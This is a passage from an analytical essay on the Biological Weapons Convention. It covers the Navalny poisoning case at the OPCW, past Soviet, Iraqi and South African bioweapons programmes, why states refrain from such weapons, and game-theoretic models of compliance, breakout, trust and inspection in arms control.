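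The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaking both the Chemical Weapons Convention and, "in this instance", the Biological Weapons Convention. Both treaties cover toxins, but the five governments reported the breach only to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They have neither called a consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention nor complained to the Security Council. Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events on the August 2026 Working Group session do not mention the case.

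Barry de Vries, a legal scholar, gives the obvious reason in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026). The chemical treaty has an organisation that can investigate without going through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* suggests another reason, which is that a complaint to the Council would have let Russia see all the evidence the five had collected.

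Russia denies the charge. According to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026), Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absurd insinuations" and argued that the organisation could not discuss epibatidine because toxins belonged under the Biological Weapons Convention. Accepting that argument would have moved the case from a treaty with inspectors to one without them. In March he told the OPCW's Executive Council that somebody in the West might have added the poison to the samples, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

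The head of the OPCW rejected the legal argument and confirmed that the chemical treaty covers epibatidine. Britain's representative, Chris Rampling, thanked him in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* and called on Russia to answer formal questions under that treaty. The sanctions that followed also concerned chemical weapons. On 3 July the European Union sanctioned six Russians under its chemical weapons rules, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (2026), a Maltese government notice. Three days later Britain sanctioned seven people and two institutes. One of the seven had co-written a paper on tests of epibatidine. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* refers throughout to chemical weapons.

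Inspectors might not have settled the matter either. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that someone had probably made the poison in an ordinary chemical laboratory and could easily have removed the traces. No state has used the chemical treaty's procedure for inspecting a suspect site at short notice. Still, the OPCW gave the five governments somewhere to take their evidence and a right to demand answers.

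### How each case came to light

The dates for the three historical programmes are fairly firm. The last three rows concern accusations that the accused governments deny.

| Case | Time before exposure | Who or what exposed it | What the Convention's procedures contributed | Cost to the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection; strong suspicion after 5 | The Sverdlovsk accident, two defectors, then Yeltsin | A basis for American questions in 1980, which drew a false answer; a partial admission on Form F in 1992 | No formal penalty; private pressure and intrusive visits, followed by Western aid |
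| Iraq | About 10 years from the mid-1980s; 4 from ratification | UN inspectors, then Hussein Kamel's defection | None; the inspectors' powers came from the Security Council | Loss of its main plant, longer sanctions and lasting distrust |
| South Africa | 13 years until foreign governments raised it privately; about 17 until public hearings | Foreign intelligence, a drugs arrest and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission | No formal proceedings | No international penalty; a court acquitted the programme's head |
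| Russia today (American finding) | Unknown; the United States has made the charge in various forms since 1993 | American intelligence | Declarations whose gaps the United States can point to | American sanctions |
| North Korea (American finding) | Unknown; a party since 1987 | American intelligence | One empty declaration, in 1990 | No known penalty under the Convention |
| Navalny's death (finding by five European states) | 2 years | Smuggled samples and national laboratories | None; the five states went to the OPCW | European Union and British sanctions on individuals and institutes |

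## Did the treaty and the taboo restrain states?

The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all worked on biological weapons after signing the Convention, but most governments seem never to have tried to develop them. Supporters of the Convention credit the treaty or the taboo behind it, but there are other possible explanations. The weapons may be of little use to armies or too hard to make, and fear of nuclear retaliation may stop anyone from using them. There may also be more programmes than outsiders know about.

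Researchers have made less progress on this question than one might expect after fifty years. Paxton (2024) admits in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection, that specialists lack a "grounded understanding" of why states do or don't pursue biological weapons.

The possible explanations for states' restraint predict different things. The Convention can only explain restraint that began after governments negotiated it. Technical difficulty should hold back terrorists as well as states. Nuclear deterrence should protect countries with nuclear weapons, and their allies, better than it protects others. If a taboo restrains governments, they should avoid biological weapons even when they expect them to be useful.

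### Counting secret programmes

Seth Carus of the US National Defense University made the most thorough public count of states with biological weapons programmes, using unclassified sources covering 1915 to 2015. As Paxton reports, 44 states had come under suspicion at some point. Carus concluded that 18 of them probably never had a programme and that three only considered one, which left 23.

The 23 include states that only "possibly" had a programme, so the figure is a high estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts "at least 12", and the two figures probably differ because they use different standards of proof. In Carus's results, about two in five of the suspected states probably had no programme, which is a reason to be cautious about accusations.

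Secrecy, by contrast, is likely to make a count for recent years too low, because some of today's programmes would not have surfaced yet. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, a set of lecture slides, notes that most past programmes were short, small and crude, and meant for the battlefield, sabotage or assassination. Their size made them hard to find, and many came to light only after they had ended.

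According to Carus's figures, the number of active programmes rose from none in 1920 to a peak of possibly eight in 1990, 15 years after the Convention came into force. This counts against the claim that the treaty stopped the weapons from spreading. But the United Nations also had about three times as many members in 1990 as at its founding in 1945, and far more of them had modern laboratories. Eight programmes among roughly 160 members is still a small share, and there might have been more without the Convention.

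The number seems to have fallen since then, as the Soviet state broke up, Iraq lost a war and apartheid ended in South Africa, none of which the Convention caused.

### The record of use

Attacks are harder to hide than laboratories, and there have been very few. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) identifies German sabotage in the First World War as the first organised campaign by a state. Japan's attacks on China before and during the Second World War were far larger. Almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians.

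States have used biological weapons very little since 1945, and the known uses were no more advanced than those of German saboteurs in the First World War. The true number of uses may be even lower, since Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some supposed attacks never took place or rest on poor evidence.

Large-scale use of biological weapons stopped 30 years before the Convention came into force, so something else must explain the restraint during those years. Whatever it was presumably continued to restrain states afterwards. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned use, but it had not stopped Japan, which had signed without ratifying.

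There is also little sign that anyone came close to using biological weapons. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019), a series of posts about why so many programmes led to so little use, finds no apparent "close call" with biological warfare. If leaders had often wanted to use germs and held back, historians should have found records of some of their arguments. The absence of such records suggests that the weapons seldom looked useful. However, a strong enough taboo could also have kept the subject from coming up, and the most important Soviet documents are still secret.

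Nuclear deterrence can explain part of the record. Nixon privately planned to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and other governments could guess this. Iraq is the most informative case. It had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, so a horror of poison was clearly not restraining it. Yet it did not use its germ and toxin weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, when it faced a coalition that included three nuclear powers. Iraqi leaders may have feared retaliation or doubted that the weapons would work, and either explanation is more likely than a taboo.

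Deterrence does not explain why nuclear powers refrained from using biological weapons against enemies who could not retaliate with comparable weapons. The Soviet Union fought Afghan guerrillas for nine years while building the largest biological arsenal in history, but there is no confirmed case of Soviet forces using it against them. Germs that take days to work would have been of little help against scattered guerrillas and might have infected Soviet troops. Low military value explains this restraint at least as well as moral objections do.

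### Easy to grow, hard to turn into a weapon

Anyone can grow dangerous germs quickly and cheaply, as the British warned in 1968, but armies have found it much harder to turn them into weapons. Britain, Canada and the United States pooled their work in the early 1940s, according to UNIDIR (2000), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. After enormous spending, they had no working offensive weapon apart from a limited British ability to retaliate against German cattle with anthrax.

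Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues that later programmes disappointed too. In her essay for Paxton's collection, she estimates that the American programme lasted 27 years and cost $700 million. It produced a small arsenal of bombs but no missile that could deliver germs. The Soviet programme lasted about 60 years and cost billions. It turned well-known germs into weapons but, in her view, failed in its last 20 years to develop new engineered germs or a ballistic missile warhead that would protect germs on re-entry. Her verdict is harsher than the Congressional Research Service's.

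Her explanation starts with the fact that germs are alive, so they can change or die during mass production, storage and release. American workers never fully solved the problem of contaminated batches, and they found that botulinum toxin lost its strength when they turned it into a fine spray.

Solving such problems takes skills that are hard to write down. When scientists at Stony Brook in New York assembled a poliovirus in 2002, they had to crush cells in a hand-operated grinder. Too much pressure destroyed the cells and too little left them whole. Some of the team mastered the technique, while others struggled.

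Secrecy makes it harder to pass such skills on. To avoid detection, a government splits the work between teams and forbids them to talk to each other, so a solution found in one laboratory may never reach another. Managers also choose staff for loyalty, and Iraq replaced experienced scientists with party members. Some Soviet staff faked their results.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, reviewed *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the book in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first set out this argument. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objected that she never made clear what would count as success. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city, yet she did not seem to treat it as a weapon. Hymans thought it might be easier to kill civilians on a huge scale than to give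 an army a precise and predictable weapon. South Africa's programme also did what the people in charge of it wanted, since death squads linked to the government made extensive use of its assassination weapons.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a working weapon to be one that could cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq and South Africa failed. The standard is reasonable for comparing military programmes, but the Convention's ban is much broader, and a government that wanted to poison a few opponents would not need a weapon that met that standard.

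Technical difficulty therefore explains why few states ended up with biological weapons that an army would want, but it explains less well why so few tried to develop them. A government learns how hard the work is mainly by doing it, and since the mid-1980s American intelligence assessments have described the weapons as quick and simple to develop. Governments that believed this should have found the weapons tempting. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999 that American warnings about how easy the weapons were to make had drawn his group's attention to them.

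Terrorists are a useful comparison because no treaty binds them and some set out to break taboos. Carus lists only a handful of cases. Followers of the guru Rajneesh made more than 750 people ill in Oregon in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with germs and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. Al-Qaeda got no further than early research. Aum's failure is good evidence that technical difficulty limits the use of biological weapons, though a government has far more time, space and staff.

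The treaty may be responsible for some of the difficulty. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the Convention forced every remaining programme into secrecy, which led to bad management and bad science. If so, the treaty would have hindered even the states that broke it. But governments were already hiding these programmes before the ban, and the American one disappointed its managers while it was still legal. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme from foreign governments after 1975, yet that programme still outgrew every other. The Convention probably made cheating slower and more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much.

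### Where the taboo came from

A treaty deserves less credit for writing down an existing taboo than for creating one, so the taboo's origin matters. In the best-known account, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness could explain why people came to treat it as uniquely illegitimate, since armies have accepted other cruel weapons. He attributed the taboo in large part to historical accident and politics. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to ban gas shells before such weapons had been shown to work. Later diplomats could appeal to that ban even after armies had broken it in the First World War.

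In *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, Cole looks for older roots of the taboo in both biology and culture. He surveys the use of poison by other species, tribal groups and ancient societies, and considers whether snakes shaped human attitudes to it. Such origins are hard to test, but if he is right, revulsion at poison weapons is far older than modern arms control, and treaties mostly gave it legal form.

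Michelle Bentley, a British scholar of international relations, thinks the taboo on biological weapons needs its own explanation. In War on the Rocks' *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, she attributes it to disgust at disease and to the way an infection invades the body. A person can run from a gunman but not from an infection inside them. People also regard the weapons as indiscriminate, although anthrax, for example, does not spread from person to person. Bentley cites James Leonard, the American negotiator, who said the Convention would put the taboo "on the books". His remark and the "even greater abhorrence" that the British had noted in 1968 both support the view that the taboo existed before the Convention.

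Bentley's best evidence that the taboo restrains governments comes from the early 1990s. When Russia admitted to the Soviet programme, no other state took this as permission to start its own. The United States did not revive the programme it had given up in 1969, and governments condemned the weapons more strongly than before. But the United States had given them up largely because it saw little use for them. The Soviet programme had not saved the Soviet Union, so it gave the United States no reason to change its mind. Bentley also argues that COVID-19 has strengthened the taboo, and cites American and British strategies that promise to uphold norms. These documents show what governments want to be seen to support, not what they would do in a war.

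Survey experiments offer a more direct test of whether people would reject a banned or stigmatised weapon when it was useful. In the best-known one, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Most preferred the conventional strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but many more chose the nuclear one when they read that it was much more likely to destroy the target. Opposition to biological weapons may be firmer, because disease disgusts people in a way that an explosion does not. The public also has little chance to object to a secret weapons programme.

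### Does hiding a programme count for or against the taboo?

Carus notes that all known biological weapons programmes were highly secret even when they were legal, and takes this as a sign of a strong taboo. A sceptic could say that a taboo does little to restrain governments if they break it in private.

Secrecy alone does not show whether the taboo influenced states, because armies hide many kinds of new weapons. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and that is not usually taken as a sign of shame. Hiding germ weapons also has a practical advantage, since an enemy that knows which germ to expect can prepare a vaccine.

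How governments behave once a weapon works is a better guide to whether the treaty and the taboo restrained them. Nuclear states usually announce their weapons, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. No state has announced a biological weapon since the Convention came into force. The Soviet Union kept its huge arsenal secret and so gave up whatever deterrent value it might have had. Governments accused of having biological weapons today deny it, even when hinting that they had them might frighten their enemies.

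A state that has to hide a biological weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it, train ordinary troops to use it or sell it abroad, and it has to trust everyone involved to keep quiet. The taboo and the treaty both give states reasons for secrecy, and their effects are hard to separate, because a government that breaks a legal promise has a reason to lie whether or not it feels any shame. But they mainly affect what states show and say. A government willing to accept the restrictions of secrecy can still build the weapons, as the Soviet leaders did.

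### Would most members have behaved the same way anyway?

Almost every party to the Convention appears to comply with it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that such a record can mislead, because states often sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance is then high because the promise was easy to keep. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and argued that deep agreements need enforcement because members have more to gain by cheating.

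In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for everyday foreign trade. Countries that accepted the rule restricted payments less, but most of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the conditions that led them to accept it, including ones that researchers cannot observe directly. The countries that accepted the rule were mainly those already inclined to follow it.

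Beth Simmons, whose earlier work von Stein had criticised, and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared countries that had accepted the rule with otherwise similar countries that had not, and still found that acceptance changed behaviour. The exchange showed that simply comparing members with non-members is not enough to tell whether a treaty constrains states. It did not prove that treaties never do, because the two sides were using the same case and disagreed about the statistics.

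The objection fits the Convention well. According to Paxton, most of the 23 states that had or probably had programmes had given them up by the time they joined. The promise required no change from the many members that never had one. The treaty may still have influenced some of the 23, however, because a government might end a programme so that it can join. Only records of a government's reasons could show whether that happened, and for most of the 23 these records are sparse.

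Violations are also easier to detect under the payments agreement than under the Convention. Other countries can see whether a government is restricting payments, so a state that intends to break the rule has a reason to stay out. The Convention has no inspectors, so a state that intends to cheat can join at little risk, as the Soviet Union did. The Convention is therefore bad at screening out states that want the weapons and at constraining them once they join.

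A stronger reply is that governments change their minds. A treaty that requires a government to give up nothing today may matter ten years later, when a new leader faces a new enemy and would have to break a promise to build the weapons. South Africa shows that the promise may not be enough, since it joined in 1975 and began Project Coast six years later. The United States is a better case for the treaty.

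### What the two superpowers did

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the Convention opened for signature, and his reasons did not depend on what other countries promised. The treaty cannot have caused his decision, so the American case seems at first to count against it.

The Convention may have helped to make the American decision to give up biological weapons last. A new president can quietly cancel a predecessor's order, but could not have left the Convention without other governments noticing. The pressure to reconsider came after 1979, when American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had an active germ weapons programme. They had similar fears about Soviet chemical weapons, which no treaty yet prohibited countries from making. In 1987 the United States started making chemical weapons again after a gap of 18 years, but it did not resume making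 biological ones.

The comparison between gas and germ weapons is suggestive, but the treaty was not the only difference. American commanders had always seen more use for gas, and the biological stocks and production lines were gone. The Convention was also loose enough for the United States to run secret projects, revealed in 2001, that officials called defensive. The treaty probably made a return to open production less likely, but probably wasn't the main reason it never happened.

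The Soviet Union is the clearest test of whether the treaty could stop a government that wanted biological weapons, and the treaty failed. Soviet leaders signed it and went on expanding their programme. The Convention may even have made the programme more attractive, since the Soviet Union's rivals had promised not to have one. It did force Soviet leaders to disguise the work as civilian research, which led to the waste that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. They never openly used the weapons, but they might have been just as cautious without a treaty, for fear of nuclear war.

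### Dividing the credit

No one can say exactly how much each explanation contributed, but low military value probably mattered most. It explains why the United States gave the weapons up, why large-scale attacks stopped long before 1975 and why most countries with other ways to defend themselves showed little interest. Technical difficulty comes next. It did not stop governments from starting programmes, but it kept most of them from achieving much.

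Nuclear deterrence is a narrower explanation. It helps to explain why nobody attacked a nuclear power or its close allies with biological weapons, but explains little about restraint in smaller wars. Hidden programmes also account for some of the apparent restraint. These were most likely small, because a second programme on the Soviet scale would have involved tens of thousands of people and been hard to keep secret for decades.

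The taboo and the Convention best explain why no state openly has biological weapons. The weapons' low value and difficulty cannot fully explain it, because a weak government might gain something by boasting or bluffing about them even if they barely worked. The taboo is older and probably did more to shape what people find acceptable. The Convention turned it into a rule that covers possession as well as use, and gave other governments grounds to complain when they suspected a breach. It may also have kept some countries that had lost interest in the weapons from taking them up again. But the Soviet Union, the only major power known to have wanted the weapons badly after the Convention took effect in 1975, built them anyway.

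## When can a promise that nobody checks hold?

The United States and the Soviet Union made the same promise under the Convention, with no inspectors in either country, and only the Soviet Union went on to build a biological arsenal. A government deciding whether to keep such a promise has to weigh what it could gain by cheating against the risk of being caught, and guess whether other governments are cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a simple way to model this decision. The illustrative numbers below stand for how much a government values each outcome, and nobody has measured them for a real treaty.

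### The temptation to cheat

Suppose several states have agreed to give up a weapon, and all but one are certain to keep the agreement. If the remaining state also complies, it gets R, the value of mutual restraint. If it cheats and the others don't catch it in time to respond, it gets T, for temptation. If they do catch it in time, it gets D, which includes the effect of any response.

Call the chance that they catch it in time p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)T + pD on average, and the state complies if restraint is worth at least as much:

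R ≥ (1 − p)T + pD

As long as T is larger than D, this compliance inequality can be rearranged to give the lowest p that will keep the state honest:

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − D)

The top of the fraction is how much more a successful cheat gains than an honest state. The bottom is what a cheat loses if others notice. Detection therefore has to be better when the gain is larger, but it can be less reliable when the penalty is heavier.

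A weapon of little use might have R = 10, T = 11 and D = 5. A state that cheats undetected gains only 1, but detection would lower its payoff by 6, from 11 to 5, so a one in six chance of detection (about 0.17) is enough to deter it. For a much more valuable weapon, with T = 30 and the same R and D, undetected cheating gains the state 20 and detection lowers its payoff by 25, so the other states need a 0.8 chance of catching it.

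A treaty without inspectors does not make p zero, because governments still have spies and satellites, and programmes still have accidents and defectors. If p were zero, D would drop out of the inequality, and the state would comply only if R was at least as large as T, meaning that it had no wish to break the promise. Nixon was roughly in that position over germ weapons in 1969. Soviet leaders apparently put T much higher, and they had good reason to think p was low.

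Heavier penalties can make up for poor detection, but only within limits. If p is 0.1, a state tempted by the weapon of little use will still comply as long as D is 1 or lower. For the valuable weapon, D would have to fall to −170, and it is hard to imagine a penalty on that scale short of war.

### Breakout

The words "in time" are important in the definition of p. Breakout means gaining a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement before others can respond. If others discover the cheating only after a breakout, the cheat already has that advantage, and their response may do it little harm.

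Suppose that D rises to 12 for this reason, while R stays at 10 and T at 30. The formula now requires a p of 20/18, or about 1.11, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. Even a state certain to be caught would get 12 by cheating and only 10 by complying. More inspectors would not help unless they also raised the alarm sooner. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who writes about monitoring AI, makes the same point in *Proving the Negative* (2026), where he writes that discovering a violation after the decisive step provides "information, not a warning".

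The temptation to break out of an agreement depends partly on where the agreement sets its limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than a country allowed none. A few secret bombs add little to a hundred, but they could greatly strengthen a state whose rivals have disarmed completely.

The Convention allows no biological weapons at all, which would make it very fragile if they were as decisive as nuclear ones. But the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage over countries with nuclear weapons, so its late discovery did less damage than it would have if the weapons had been more useful.

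### The fear of being cheated

So far we have assumed that the other states are certain to comply. A real government also has to consider that it might disarm while its rival does not.

Let q be the chance that the other side complies. If both sides cheat, the resulting arms race is worth P to each. A state that complies alone gets S. Suppose that R is 10, P is 5 and T is now 8, where T now means the average value of cheating on an honest partner after allowing for the risk of detection. (The weapon of little use gives this value if p is 0.5, since 8 is the average of 11 and 5.) This state would rather comply than cheat, as long as the other side complies too.

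Complying is worth R with probability q and S otherwise. Cheating is worth T with probability q and P otherwise. The state therefore complies if

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P

which gives the trust condition:

q ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

P − S is what a state loses by staying honest when its rival cheats, and R − T is what it gains by staying honest when its rival does the same. If S is 0, the possible loss is 5 and the possible gain is 2, so the state needs to believe there is at least a 5/7 chance (about 71 per cent) that its rival will comply. If S is 4, the possible loss is 1, and a chance of one in three is enough. The state's wishes and its rival's character are the same in both cases, but the state needs less trust in the second because it would lose less if its rival cheated.

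*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's Stag Hunt to show how distrust can prevent cooperation that everyone wants. A group of hunters can eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others may chase a rabbit first. Cooperation is harder still if T, the payoff from cheating a partner who complies, is larger than R, the payoff when both comply, even after allowing for the risk of detection. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state playing only once would cheat even a partner it knew to be honest.

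Jervis thought fear of exploitation was the strongest force pushing states to arm. His examples include the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States was far enough ahead to survive even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. In the terms used here, the two camps disagreed about S, so they could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still recommended opposite policies.

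For the United States in 1972, S was probably close to P, because it had already given up germ weapons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. When S equals P, the lowest q that meets the trust condition is zero. The American government could therefore sign the Convention without trusting the Soviet Union, so its signature is weak evidence of whether states would accept an unchecked ban on something they valued more.

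The two conditions interact, because a higher p reduces the trust a state needs. If p only just meets the minimum in the compliance inequality, cheating is worth exactly as much as honesty, and the slightest doubt about the other side will lead a state to cheat. For the treaty to hold despite some doubt, p must exceed that minimum. In the example with S = 0, raising p from 0.5 to certainty lowers the value of cheating from 8 to 5, and the trust a state needs falls from 5/7 to 1/2. Early detection also helps by raising S, because a state that learns quickly of its rival's cheating has time to respond.

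A government can also try to raise q by showing that it means to comply. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models this with costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to make. They work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. By this standard, Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a weak signal, because he thought the weapons were useless.

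Repetition can also help. When states expect to deal with each other for years, one that cheats risks losing all later cooperation, which lowers D. However, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that states must also be able to distinguish cooperation from cheating. Even in a long relationship, a government cannot respond to a violation it doesn't know about.

### When access gives too much away

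If p is too low, the obvious remedy is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, asked why states so rarely do this, given that arms races are expensive for everyone. They built a model in which one state might arm and another might monitor it. They found that a deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

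Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites partly to keep Saddam safe, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's account, this helped bring about the 2003 war, after Iraq had stopped its programmes.

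British ministers faced a milder version of the problem in the early 1930s. France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to come with inspections. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". That discovery would have made Britain's guarantee of France's security look hollow.

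The same governments did limit large warships between the wars, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, meaning that the state being watched gives no special access. Such a deal works if outside observation is good enough to offset the temptation to cheat. The naval treaties limited this part of the arms race until the mid-1930s, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 did something similar for long-range missiles once they could be counted by satellite.

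The Convention also has no inspections, but it covers weapons work that spies and satellites can barely detect. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, it should hold only for states that have little temptation to cheat, which is roughly what happened.

Careful design can sometimes make inspections safer. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

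In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. An arms race wastes resources, so the monitoring state can offer part of the savings from avoiding one as a reward for restraint. In the breakout example, it could offer concessions that raised R from 10 to above 12. But the model assumes that a state can arm only a little between checks. If a state could get everything it wanted in one step, the savings might not be enough to persuade it not to arm.

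They estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending better-designed inspections could have prevented.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Giving inspectors access is more dangerous for some technologies than for others. Vaynman later studied why with Tristan Volpe, another political scientist. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and industry. Inspectors need closer access if the uses look alike, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty if the technology is widespread. Daley uses these ideas to think about AI.

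| | Few uses, kept apart from other work | Many uses across the armed forces or industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos: few obstacles, and satellites can do much of the checking | Warships: little need for inspectors, and good reason to keep them out |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it | Modern biology: close inspection needed, and it exposes a great deal |

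Nuclear inspections show how much the second feature matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need detailed access. States have accepted this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. It is just as hard to tell whether a fermenter is being used for weapons, but the fermenter may be in a drug factory or a biodefence laboratory, the two kinds of site whose secrets the United States wanted to protect in 2001.

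Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the technologies they place there, which include cyber weapons and drones, only biology has a treaty banning the weapons, and they consider that treaty badly flawed because of its verification problems. Their categories describe obstacles to arms control but don't predict outcomes, because Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave out other influences, such as how much states want the weapon. Governments were able to agree on the Convention because they went ahead without solving these obstacles.

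The technology also does not settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than the science of earthquakes. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

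### What happens after detection?

A high p is of little use if nobody acts on the violations found. Fred Iklé, who later ran the American disarmament agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the American research institute RAND, that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", complaining that the disarmament debate was all about finding violations, when what mattered was whether the violator would "stand to gain in the end".

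*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's reasoning. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that economic and political sanctions would last, because the injured country might have more important plans. Western leaders fit that pattern when they raised the Soviet breach only in private while negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany.

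Iklé divided military responses to a violation into those that only restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty and those that go further and punish the violator. He thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent. A violator might reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it would gain if nobody caught it and be no worse off than before the treaty if somebody did.

The compliance inequality shows when he was right. Restoration returns the cheating state to an arms race, so D equals P, which was 5 in the earlier example. A state that values the agreement at 10 loses a lot if that happens. If it values the agreement at only 6, with T still at 11, the necessary p rises from 0.17 to 0.83, because it loses little when the treaty collapses. A punishment that lowered D to −5 would reduce the necessary p to about 0.31.

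But punishment also burdens the states that impose it. Iklé wrote that they must be ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and accepting the risks of a sharper arms race. A potential cheat can discount D if it doubts that they will make this sacrifice, however strong the evidence of its cheating.

The historical record gives his pessimism some support. NIPP (2018), an American research institute, examined four sets of violations whose main facts were not in dispute: Germany's breaches of the disarmament terms imposed after the First World War, a Soviet radar that broke the treaty limiting missile defences, and the Iraqi and North Korean weapons programmes. All four went on for years. But a study of enforcement is less likely to include cases that governments settled quickly, so these four cannot show how often detection fails to bring a response.

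Roberts points out that in a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Iklé was writing about two superpowers and had less reason to consider this problem. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. The more members a treaty has, the easier it may be for each to leave the burden of enforcement to others.

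### What the numbers leave out

The model treats each state as a single person with settled preferences, but governments are divided. The Soviet biologists and officers who gained money and institutes from the germ programme had their own T, regardless of what the programme did for the country. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders decided during the missile talks of the 1980s that the armed forces were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them. The leaders had changed their view of how much inspections would harm the country, even though the missiles were the same.

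A government may also break a promise it means to keep. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Even a government that controls its forces perfectly cannot bind its successors, as Jervis notes, so whether a treaty holds may depend on what a leader who takes office decades later would gain by breaking it.

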